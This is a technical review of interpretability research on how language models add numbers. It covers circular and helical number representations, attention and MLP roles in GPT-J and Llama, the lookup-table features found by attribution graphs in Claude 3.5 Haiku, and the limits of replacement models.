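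Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. It memorized these pairs first and learned to solve new ones much later, a pattern called grokking. The trained network relied on five frequencies, with periods between 2.2 and 8.1. For each frequency, Nanda and colleagues found directions in the MLP's activations that follow cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which explain more than 90% of the variance along those directions. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

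This is strong evidence, but it comes from a network that learned only one task. Sums modulo 113 also wrap around, so the network, unlike a language model, never has to represent how large a sum is.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues found that some networks add on circles without multiplying coordinates. In what they call the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points:

½ · (point for a + point for b) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)]

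The average lies inside the circle, at half the angle of the sum or directly opposite. For 6 and 8 on the period-10 circle, it lies at 252 degrees, and doubling that gives 504, or 144 degrees again. For 1 and 3, it lies on the opposite side, at 72 degrees, and doubling that also gives 144. All pairs whose sums end in the same digit have averages on one line through the center, so the network only has to find the right line. It can do this with an operation like taking an absolute value, which is easy for MLP neurons.

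The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. On a circle with period 10, the average of 3 and 8 is the center, and so is the average of 4 and 9, even though the sums end in different digits, 1 and 3. The score of the right answer is multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and circles with other frequencies can help when this factor is small. In one network trained modulo 59, Zhong and colleagues got 32.8% accuracy when they kept a single circle in the embeddings and 91.4% when they kept three.

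That network had constant attention, which always weights both inputs equally. Its scores depended on a−b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The scores of a network with ordinary attention showed no dependence on a−b, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that this network used the Clock algorithm, with attention performing the multiplication.

Later work disputes that networks learn two distinct algorithms, Clock and Pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both as versions of one procedure, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and several frequencies together leave only one. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reanalyzed trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs to the MLP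 neurons formed the same flat disc in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network, with two principal components explaining more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that the Clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally in practice.

If they are right, the MLP receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, which attention has not multiplied together. The MLP must then do the nonlinear computation, even in the small networks where the Clock algorithm got its name.

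Kantamneni and Tegmark use "Clock" more loosely, for any method that turns the helices of a and b into a helix of a+b. Their results for GPT-J are compatible with either algorithm.

### The path through GPT-J

To trace how GPT-J builds the answer at the last token of the prompt, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted helices to the vectors there and patched the fits into the model, as they had done for the input numbers. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a+b restored the answer better than 27 principal components did. GPT-J therefore has a periodic code for the sum at this position. The researchers next looked for the components that create it.

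They measured each component's total effect and direct effect. The total effect is how much patching the component's output raises the logit of the right answer. The direct effect is the part of that increase that reaches the logits without passing through later layers. A component with a large total effect and a small direct effect mainly supplies information to other components.

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each, or 448 heads. Patching 17 of them gives 80% of the effect of patching all 448. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 20 and sorted them into three types:

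| Type | Heads | Layers | Attend to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operand heads | 11 | 9–14, except two in 16 and 18 | a and b | helices of a and b, mostly for later MLPs |
| Mixed heads | 4 | 15–18 | a, b and the last token | helices of a, b and a+b, for later MLPs |
| Output heads | 5 | 24–26, except one in 19 | the last token | helix of a+b, for the logits |

To check the sorting, they replaced each head's output with the helices for its type. They also limited operand heads to indirect effects and output heads to direct ones. This kept almost 80% of the effect of the 20 heads' real outputs, and 70% even with no mixed heads. Only the mixed heads could be helping to create the sum, so attention seems to play a small part in that step.

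The MLPs matter more. Patching eleven of the 28 (layers 14, 16 to 23, 26 and 27) gives 95% of the effect of patching them all. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix of a+b fits the MLP outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect is indirect. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and more of the effect is direct. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that MLPs 14–18 build the helix of the sum and MLPs 19–27 turn it into an answer.

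The inputs to individual neurons support this. About 1% of GPT-J's MLP neurons (4,587) were enough to solve 80% of prompts when the researchers fixed the rest at their average values. They modeled the input to each of these neurons' activation functions as a combination of straight lines and waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 in a, b and a+b. Replacing the true inputs with these fits kept about 75% of the performance. Neurons before layer 19 depend mostly on the terms in a and b, and later ones mostly on the terms in a+b.

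Kantamneni and Tegmark have evidence for what goes into MLPs 14–18 and what comes out, but they could not isolate the step in between, where the Clock algorithm would multiply sines and cosines. They suspect that the model uses the angle-addition identities, though they allow that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods working together. A method like the Pizza algorithm should produce a weaker period-10 signal for 3+8 than for 5+6, but they do not report testing for this.

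When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too small 45.7% of the time and 10 too large 27.9% of the time. Forgotten carries don't seem to explain the answers that are 10 too small, since these were not significantly more common when the last digits of a and b added up to 10 or more. The fault is more likely in the last stage, where the scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so that 85 and 105 also score highly when the answer is 95. The scores also tend to decline as numbers get larger, which would explain why answers are more often too small than too large.

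This account fits Llama-3.1-8B less well. Its last-token vectors also contain a helix of a+b, but patching it in restores less of the answer than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's different type of MLP might allow other methods of addition, but they leave the question open.

### Locating the sum in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, published in May 2026, gives a much more detailed account of Llama-3.1-8B. It mainly covers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and 24-hour time. Earlier research had found that Llama represents months and weekdays on circles, so it could in principle answer the August question by moving six steps around a circle of twelve.

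Llama's accuracy on month questions suggests that it does not add months by moving around a circle, where going past December should be no harder than any other step. Llama answered every question correctly when the count stayed within the year, but only 55% of those that went past December.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two inputs. This method searches for a small set of directions in the residual stream that contains a chosen piece of information. It learns the directions by swapping them between prompts and checking whether the answer changes as expected. For example, if the directions contain the number of months, swapping them from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to October. The best sets had 8 to 16 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

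The table shows how often swaps at the last token in layer 18 had the predicted effect on new pairs of prompts:

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Number to add, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For the calendar and clock questions, the model still holds the two inputs separately just before the layer-18 MLP. Just after it, the result is present, and the success rate for swapping the starting month is about 80 percentage points lower. The MLP therefore performs a major part of the calculation. For plain addition, the inputs are already harder to separate before the MLP, so the model may start combining them earlier.

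The researchers could not reliably find a circle of months or weekdays at the last token until layers 22 to 25. If layer 18 has the result but no circle of twelve, it may contain an ordinary sum.

### The same sum for months and numbers

The researchers tested this idea by taking the result directions from a prompt about months and inserting them into an unrelated addition prompt. For example, August is the eighth month, so asking for six months after August should produce the sum 14 inside the model. More than 60% of the time, the model then gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and the swap never raised the probability of a month. Month prompts with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but swaps from them produced different numbers.

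Swaps in the other direction also worked. If the result of 6+8 is inserted into a month question, the model should answer February. At layer 18, such swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time in all three tasks. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

When Llama answered a month question incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, the swap still revealed the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time. In those cases the model apparently added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month (here June). *Arithmetic in the Wild* does not explain how later layers make the conversion.

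Weekdays fit less well. When the researchers swapped sums from weekday questions into addition prompts, the results came out 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But the steering experiments worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers call this messy and offer no firm explanation. Weekdays have no standard numbering in text, so the model may not have a consistent one.

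*Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026), a follow-up on cyclic tasks, tests whether the circuit for one task can repair another. It argues that differences between the operations limit how far their circuits can share a structure.

### Why 14 also raises 114

The researchers call the extra 100 an echo, and its size follows from the periods of Llama's circles. The steering experiments on months used periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. 14 and 64 share a position on the period-50 circle but are on opposite sides of the period-20 circle. The next number above 14 that matches it on all five circles is 114. A circle of period 100 would not separate 14 from 114.

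The swap therefore transfers the remainders but not the hundreds digit. The month questions don't require one because their largest sum is 36. In an addition prompt, sums can reach 200, so the remainders alone leave two possible answers.

Llama gets 97.2% of ordinary sums in this range right, so it must normally have some other information that separates 14 from 114. This could be a linear size component or a slower wave. The probes in *Arithmetic in the Wild* only went up to period 150, so they could not have found a wave of period 200, which would put 14 and 114 half a cycle apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many neurons in GPT-J affect the answer scores with a period of about 200.

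### The 28 neurons

To find the neurons that write the sum, the researchers then scored each neuron in the layer-18 MLP by how much of its output lies in the result directions for addition. They kept the 28 with scores above 0.4, about 0.2% of the layer. The same rule selects 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-5 group is active at every fifth sum, and its output lies in the plane of the period-5 circle. This grouping is good evidence that the neurons compute with periodic features, because the selection rule did not use periods and could have picked neurons that each write a mixture of waves.

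Removing the neurons shows how much the model relies on them:

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 active in this MLP | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, adding 1–7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months, adding 1–12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours, adding 1–24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition, 1–100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to addition. But without them the model still gets about a quarter of ordinary sums right, so other neurons or layers must also contribute. When only the 28 are active, most of the new addition errors occur where both numbers are large. The researchers suspect that their cutoff missed some neurons with long periods.

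Each neuron has a fixed output direction, which can be drawn as an arrow on its circle. The neuron's activation sets the arrow's length and can reverse its direction. For four hours after 18:00, the period-5 neurons' arrows add up to an arrow pointing to 2, as do the period-10 neurons' arrows. Both match the correct answer, 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 or 10.

The period-2 group has only two neurons. One responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Setting just these two to zero shifts probability from the right answer to its neighbors, which have the wrong parity.

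Llama's MLPs are gated, so they also contain an explicit multiplication. Each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, passes one through an activation function and multiplies the result by the other. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting hour and the other on the number of hours to add, so the multiplication combines the two inputs directly. For example, one reading of a period-5 neuron is high when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is high when the number to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on.

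This is the closest any of these studies comes to the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. It still does not demonstrate the Clock algorithm, because the researchers did not show that the products match the terms of the angle-addition identities, and the clean split appears only for calendar and clock questions. In plain addition, both readings of all 28 neurons respond to both numbers.

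Steering required enlarging the circles tenfold, and even then the results varied by prompt. It worked well for "seven months after January" but mostly failed for "three months after January". In its own summary of the work, Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

### Attention and MLPs in the three models

In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, attention appeared to do most of the remainder computation, while in GPT-J and Llama the MLPs do it. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes both the GPT-2-XL result and the helix account as findings about language models, although the two place the remainder computation in different parts of the network.

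| | GPT-2-XL | GPT-J | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on addition | yes | no | no |
| Numbers added | 0–260 | 0–99 | 1–100 |
| Type of MLP | simple | simple | gated |
| Main test | removing frequencies from outputs | patching components and fitted helices | swapping directions, removing neurons |
| Most work on remainders | attention | MLPs 14–18 | MLP 18 |

The evidence for MLPs is strongest in Llama. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) studied three-digit sums in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Removing attention from layer 18 onward left accuracy at 99.9% or higher, but removing it from layer 17 onward reduced accuracy to almost zero. Yan's text puts the boundary one layer earlier than the table of results does. Yan numbers the layers from 1 and *Arithmetic in the Wild* numbers them from 0, so the MLP with the 28 neurons comes after the last attention layer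 that Yan found necessary. If the two models work alike, addition no longer requires attention by the time that MLP computes the sum.

*Assign and Add* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in a small transformer. Attention looks up the values assigned to variables and passes them to an MLP, which performs the modular addition.

Fine-tuning could explain why GPT-2-XL differs, since the model could barely add before it was fine-tuned. Llama's gated MLPs make multiplication easy, which may favor the use of MLPs in that model. But GPT-J has simple MLPs like those of GPT-2-XL, so the MLP type cannot be the whole explanation.

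The difference in method may matter more. Zhou and colleagues removed high frequencies from everything that attention adds to the number scores. But attention also has to copy the two input numbers, including their remainders, to the last position. Because GPT-2-XL uses the same matrix for its embeddings and output, waves in the copied numbers could easily appear in the scores. The filter would then remove those waves before an MLP could use them to add the numbers. In that case, the drop in accuracy would partly measure the loss of the inputs, and it could occur even if attention computed no remainder of the sum.

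This does not explain everything, because some attention layers in GPT-2-XL favor numbers with the same remainder as the *answer*. But GPT-J has heads that do this too. Its five output heads, which depend mainly on earlier MLPs, copy the finished helix of a+b from the last token to the logits. Zhou and colleagues took their averaged spectra from the last 15 of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, where similar heads would likely appear.

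The two models may therefore be more alike than the published summaries suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not trace GPT-2-XL's heads. An experiment could sort the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL's heads into operand and output heads and filter each group separately. This would show whether the model's attention computes remainders or only moves them.

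## Approximate and exact pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that trace how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and the addition circuit, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines the circuit in other kinds of text. Haiku computes the rough size of a sum and its last digit in separate pathways and then combines them. It correctly computes all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Unlike GPT-J and Llama, Haiku is not an open model, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on it.

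### Attribution graphs

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to follow a computation neuron by neuron. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLP outputs with as few active units as possible. Each unit, called a feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

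For each prompt they study, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong, as fixed correction terms called error nodes. They also keep the attention patterns from the original run. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and the input to any feature t is a plain sum over the active features, tokens and error nodes s that come before it:

input(t) = Σ activity(s) · w(s→t)

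Each term of the sum is one arrow in an attribution graph. A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers cut it to about a tenth of its nodes and group similar features by hand. The cut keeps roughly 80% of the behavior the graph explains. The graph is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the real model, usually by reversing the sign of their activity, and check whether later features and the answer change as expected.

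### From 36+59 to 95

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains these two chains, among others:

| Stage | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One number | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| Both numbers | something near 36 plus something near 60 | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Sum | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

The labels in the size column are rough. For example, 36 and 60 add up to 96, not 92. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a medium-precision pathway between the approximate and exact ones.

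The last-digit pathway leaves candidates such as 85, 95 and 105, of which 95 is the closest to the estimate of 92. An estimate below 90 would have favored 85, and one above 100 would have favored 105. Features for "near 92" raise the scores of numbers in that region, and features for "ends in 5" raise the scores of 85, 95 and 105, so 95 gets the most support without the model needing to measure these distances. Part of this merging happens before the output, in a feature for sums that end in 95.

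The interventions support the separation between the size and last-digit pathways. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 or in 9, the whole last-digit pathway weakened, while the "near 92" features stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number weakened the size pathway but did not affect the last-digit pathway.

Haiku confidently answered 98 when the "ends in 6" features were suppressed. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is what 9+9 would give. If the same pattern held, suppressing "ends in 9" would have given 92, from 6+6, but Haiku answered 91. The suppression reversed the features' sign, which does more than remove them, so the particular wrong digit probably means little.

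When the researchers suppressed the features for 6+9, the answer spread over a range of about 5. This range is narrower than the gap of 10 between numbers with the same last digit, so the rest of the circuit is precise enough to choose 95 over 85.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same two-pathway features. The model had learned to explain addition from text written by people, separately from learning to add.

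### Reading operand plots

The feature labels come from operand plots. An operand plot is a square of 100 by 100 cells, one for each sum a+b with both numbers from 0 to 99, and it shows how active a feature is at the equals sign for each sum. All the cells with the same sum lie on one diagonal. The shape of the active region therefore reveals what the feature responds to:

| Feature responds to | Active cells |
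|---|---|
| One number near 59 | one wide band, parallel to a side |
| One number ending in 9 | 10 thin stripes, parallel to a side |
| a ending in 6 and b ending in 9 | a grid of 100 separate points |
| a near 36 and b near 60 | one patch |
| A sum near 92 | one wide diagonal band |
| A sum ending in 5 | 20 thin diagonal stripes |

A single wide band or patch indicates that the feature responds to size, and a pattern that repeats every ten cells indicates that it responds to the last digit. Diagonals show that the feature depends on the sum, not on either number separately.

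These plots completely describe how a feature behaves on two-digit addition, which is rarely possible for features in ordinary language. The researchers also used them to correct some mistakes. For example, they had looked only at examples in text and mistaken a feature for 6+9 for one that covers any sum ending in 5.

### Why the circuit needs a lookup table

The features that combine a property of each number, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues call them lookup-table features and explain why the network needs such a step. If a feature reads both numbers directly, its input has the form g(a) + h(b), with one contribution from each number. Suppose it should respond to every sum of 5, including 1+4 and 2+3. The contributions satisfy

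[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If both brackets on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one bracket on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, which do not equal 5. A feature that responds to only one pair of digits avoids this problem, and a later feature can combine the pairs whose sums end in the same digit. For sums ending in 5, these are 0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 6+9 and 7+8. A complete table of single-digit pairs has 55 entries if order does not matter.

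Lindsey and colleagues describe the 6+9 feature as responding to both 6+9 and 9+6. By the same argument, it must also respond to 6+6 or 9+9, unless an earlier step has already combined the numbers. So even this feature may not be a simple table entry.

The argument also depends on the type of MLP. It holds for neurons that apply a threshold to a sum, as Ameisen and colleagues say Haiku's do. It doesn't necessarily hold for Llama's gated neurons, which also multiply.

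The lookup table for sizes is more surprising, because if Haiku stored size only as a position along a straight line, attention could add the two positions directly and the model would not need to look up "near 36 plus near 60". Either Haiku's code for size is not a simple line, or the transcoder has split a simple line into separate features.

### The same feature in journal citations

The 6+9 feature is also active in text that contains no addition problem. In a table of astronomical observations, for example, it is active where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45.

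Lindsey and colleagues studied a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, in which the model must next predict the year, 1995. The journal published its first volume around 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this prediction includes five of the features from the simple sums, along with features related to the journal's founding year.

When the researchers replaced the 6+9 feature with one for 9+9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9+9. This is good evidence that Haiku uses the same table entry in both settings. It is still unclear how Haiku recognizes that a citation calls for addition or finds the year to add to.

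Haiku can also use a table entry for an intermediate result. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4+5 push the model toward answering 9. But other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and they help the model also use the 9 in the steps that produce 27.

### Heuristic neurons in open models

Anthropic's researchers adopted operand plots from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which had used them on individual neurons. That study covers Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without fine-tuning or a transcoder, so it is an independent check on some of the Haiku results.

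Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the neurons that most affect the answer at the equals sign. In Llama3-8B, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of each MLP in the second half of the model, were enough for nearly all of its performance. For each of the four operations this gives 3,200 neurons, and the researchers could assign 91% of them to at least one simple rule, or heuristic:

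| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Residue | the first number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | the result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Equal numbers | both numbers are the same, so subtracting gives 0 |
| Several results | the result of a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

In 226−68=158, the range neuron in the table slightly raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180. Other neurons also make small changes to the scores, and 158 gets the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of neurons a "bag of heuristics".

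To test the labels, they removed all the neurons of one heuristic and compared prompts that fit its rule with prompts that don't. Accuracy on the prompts that fit started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 points, more than it fell on the others. The drop is only partial because each answer draws on several heuristics and some neurons don't respond to all the prompts that fit their rule. In a second test, removing neurons whose rules fit a prompt did much more damage than removing the same number whose rules did not.

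Llama3-8B's errors do not seem to come from a shortage of heuristics. Prompts it answered wrongly had, on average, more neurons whose heuristics fit the prompt than those it answered correctly, but together those neurons supported the right answer slightly less.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama 3 models share a core of these neurons across bare sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activity comes from late layers and may already contain the answer, so the result shows that the neurons can deliver the answer in any format but is weaker evidence about why the original run failed. Like the journal citation, the study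 suggests that models do not learn addition separately for each kind of text.

### Lookup tables, heuristics and circles

Ameisen and colleagues call their work complementary to that of Kantamneni and Tegmark, who describe a Clock algorithm in which a model adds numbers by adding angles. They say this because Haiku's features look like high-precision and low-precision versions of the same method. By contrast, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use no robust algorithm and regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism. Naganna and colleagues also list number geometry as an alternative explanation.

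For the last digit, the accounts are easy to combine. Suppose a feature reads the positions of a and b on circles of period 10, and its input is

cos(36°·(a−6)) + cos(36°·(b−9))

This equals 2 if a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and at most 1.81 for any other pair of last digits. With a threshold of 1.81, the feature is an entry for 6+9 in a lookup table. If it then writes the point for 5 on another circle, and the features for the other pairs do the same with their own sums, the model has used the table to produce a circle for a+b, without multiplying a sine by a cosine. Kantamneni and Tegmark's broad use of "Clock" would include this method.

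One of the 28 Llama neurons described earlier is consistent with this account. It acts as a table entry for a pair of remainders, but its output lies in the plane of the period-5 circle.

Nikankin and colleagues' labels don't show which account is right either. To test a neuron for the rule "the sum is a multiple of 5", their procedure takes the one-fifth of prompts that activate the neuron most and checks how many fit the rule. A neuron that followed a pure wave of period 5 in the sum, with its peak at 0, would get a perfect score. A neuron that followed a very slow wave would be most active over one stretch of numbers and could be labeled a range heuristic. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and looked for the most important neurons at the last token, so they probably described many of the same neurons in different terms.

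*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a later Anthropic paper, makes a similar point about how Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text to predict where the line will break. Ten features, each active over its own range of counts, cover the values up to 150. The same vectors also form a twisting curve in six dimensions, and the ten features are like markers along it. The paper treats the two descriptions as equivalent ways to understand the same computation. It points out that discrete features break the computation into many pieces, which makes it harder to understand, while a curve is simpler but requires the researcher to guess the right variable first. The paper does not test addition, but addition's 55 table entries and single circle of ten digits look like the same trade-off.

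The accounts still differ in two ways. The heuristics include things that the helix leaves out, such as a rule for equal numbers. Haiku also has features that promote numbers starting with 9 or with 95. Ameisen and colleagues write that Fourier terms cannot describe these features. Enough waves can describe any pattern, but a set that includes 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999 would require many of them. Such features seem to treat a number as a string of digits.

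The accounts also suggest different errors. Adding angles works the same way for every pair of digits, whereas a table can have a weak entry, which would cause errors for one particular pair. Haiku makes no errors on two-digit sums, so those sums can't be used to test this difference. Most of GPT-J's errors are off by exactly 10, which gives little sign of weak entries.

Nikankin and colleagues' better argument is that some models generalize badly. In their tests, GPT-J solved only 23% of additions with numbers up to 300, compared with the 80.5% that Kantamneni and Tegmark measured below 100. A robust algorithm should not lose accuracy so quickly as numbers grow. But GPT-J's number vectors change abruptly at 100, so the model might have a sound method that fails because the inputs take an unfamiliar form.

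Circles, lookup features and residue heuristics seem to describe the same mechanism for the last digit. The circles describe how the model stores digits, and the lookup features describe how it combines them. The leading-digit features are more likely to be a separate mechanism. A model may also use several methods at once, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* notes about heuristics and exact computation.

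### Limits of the replacement model

All the evidence from Haiku depends on how well the transcoder matches the model. The 30-million-feature version leaves a normalized error of 21.7% in the MLP outputs. The transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer research model reconstructs the MLPs more accurately, but without error nodes it produced the same next token as the original model only half the time. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successful cases.

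The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they show that information about 36 and 59 reaches the equals sign, but not why the model attends to those tokens. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds a way to trace attention.

The interventions are less independent than they seem. The researchers froze attention, so changing one feature almost has to affect the features it feeds directly. Only effects further along are a real test. The researchers also usually picked the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect. Changes in the final answer, such as from 95 to 98 or from 1995 to 1998, are therefore the strongest evidence.

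Even an accurate transcoder may reach the right outputs by a different route from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical model whose workings are known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of shorter ones, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. Haiku's real path from 36 and 59 to 95 may therefore have more steps than the graph shows.

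The same penalty may also favor lookup features. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) trained a transcoder on a model that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a special feature for it, although the model treated that input like any other. One feature for the whole input incurs a smaller penalty than several for its parts. A feature for 6+9 could arise in the same way, since this pair of digits occurs often in text.

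But the lookup features are unlikely to be only an artifact of the transcoder. Nikankin and colleagues found ranges, remainders and digit patterns in the raw neurons of four other models, and the Llama neuron that combines two remainders is also a raw neuron. It is still uncertain whether Haiku has separate entries for 6+9, 7+8 and the other pairs, or a smoother computation that the transcoder splits into entries.

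## Which tasks rely on size and which on residues

In principle, comparison and estimation need the magnitude component of a number's vector, parity needs a periodic component, and exact addition needs both. For example, a size estimate that may be off by one is enough to show that 57 is greater than 30, but not whether it is odd. Its last digit shows that it is odd, but not how large it is.

Some tasks can use both size and residues. Comparing 57 with 58 by size alone requires a size code accurate to less than one unit. With a coarser code, a model could still compare the last digits after establishing that the tens digits match.

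### Five other tasks in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated their patching test on five tasks besides a+b, on which GPT-J answers between 80% and 98% of the questions correctly. The helix fit contains a line and four circles, the circles fit leaves out the line, and the polynomial can follow a number's size but not its last digit. The table shows how much each inserted vector raised the logit of the right answer at its best layer:

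| Task | Polynomial | Circles | Helix | PCA | Actual vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − 23 | 2.93 | 6.52 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| a // 5 (division, rounded down) | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 4.84 | 4.85 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 2.98 | 4.34 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

The polynomial column is the most useful for separating size from residues. The gap between helix and circles is less useful because the period-100 circle also tracks size.

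Subtracting 23 gives results similar to those for addition. The helix keeps 95% of the full effect and the polynomial only 39%, so GPT-J needs the residues for this task.

For division by 5, the helix and the polynomial tie. This makes sense because small errors in size often don't change the answer. The numbers from 55 to 59 all give 11, so an estimate that is one too high gives the wrong answer only for 59. In subtraction, the same error would always give the wrong answer. An exact method still needs the remainder after division by 5 to handle numbers at the edges of each block of five.

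Multiplication by 1.5 is more puzzling, because it needs an exact answer and yet the helix barely beats the polynomial. One possible reason is that the fitted helix has no circle of period 20. The last digit of 1.5a repeats only every 20 steps in a. For example, 12 and 22 have the same last digit, but multiplying them by 1.5 gives 18 and 33. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found a period-20 circle for sums in Llama-3.1-8B, so GPT-J might have one too.

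The parity results are poor evidence for either component, even though parity should be the purest test of a periodic one. Adding the line to the circles doesn't help, as expected (1.11 against 1.12), but the polynomial scores 0.88, although a curve with at most eight turns cannot follow a property that flips at every step. Even the actual vector raises the right answer's logit by only 0.98. The test tracks only that logit, so a fit that raised the logits of both 0 and 1 would score well without containing any information about parity. Measuring the gap between the two logits would fix this.

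Solving x − a = 0 amounts to copying a. Copying requires the exact number, which is consistent with the polynomial's low score, but the helix also keeps only 68% of the effect. GPT-J may copy a number partly through features that identify the token but are unrelated to its value.

PCA beats the helix on division, multiplication and copying, so Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number vectors probably have structure that the helix doesn't capture. None of the five tasks involves comparison or estimation, so evidence on tasks that should need only size has to come from other models.

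### Comparing numbers

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), the first detailed study of comparison, found less evidence for a size code than one might expect. The researchers prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. The total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones averaged 81.7%.

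The computation runs through a few attention heads, which bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. MLPs 9, 10 and 11 raise the logits of later years. When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was still 72.7%. When the inputs were swapped, it fell to −36.6%.

The vectors entering these MLPs are ordered by start year, which suggests a size code, but Hanna and colleagues could not show that the model uses this order. Removing the dimensions that showed it changed little, and erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the attention heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7%. The researchers suggest that the MLPs may work partly like a lookup table, with a memorized set of later years for each start year.

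The sharp cutoff in GPT-2's answers also suggests that the model uses something more precise than a rough size. On average, it gives the year just after the start year 6 percentage points more probability than the year just before it. A rough size estimate would give the two years almost the same probability.

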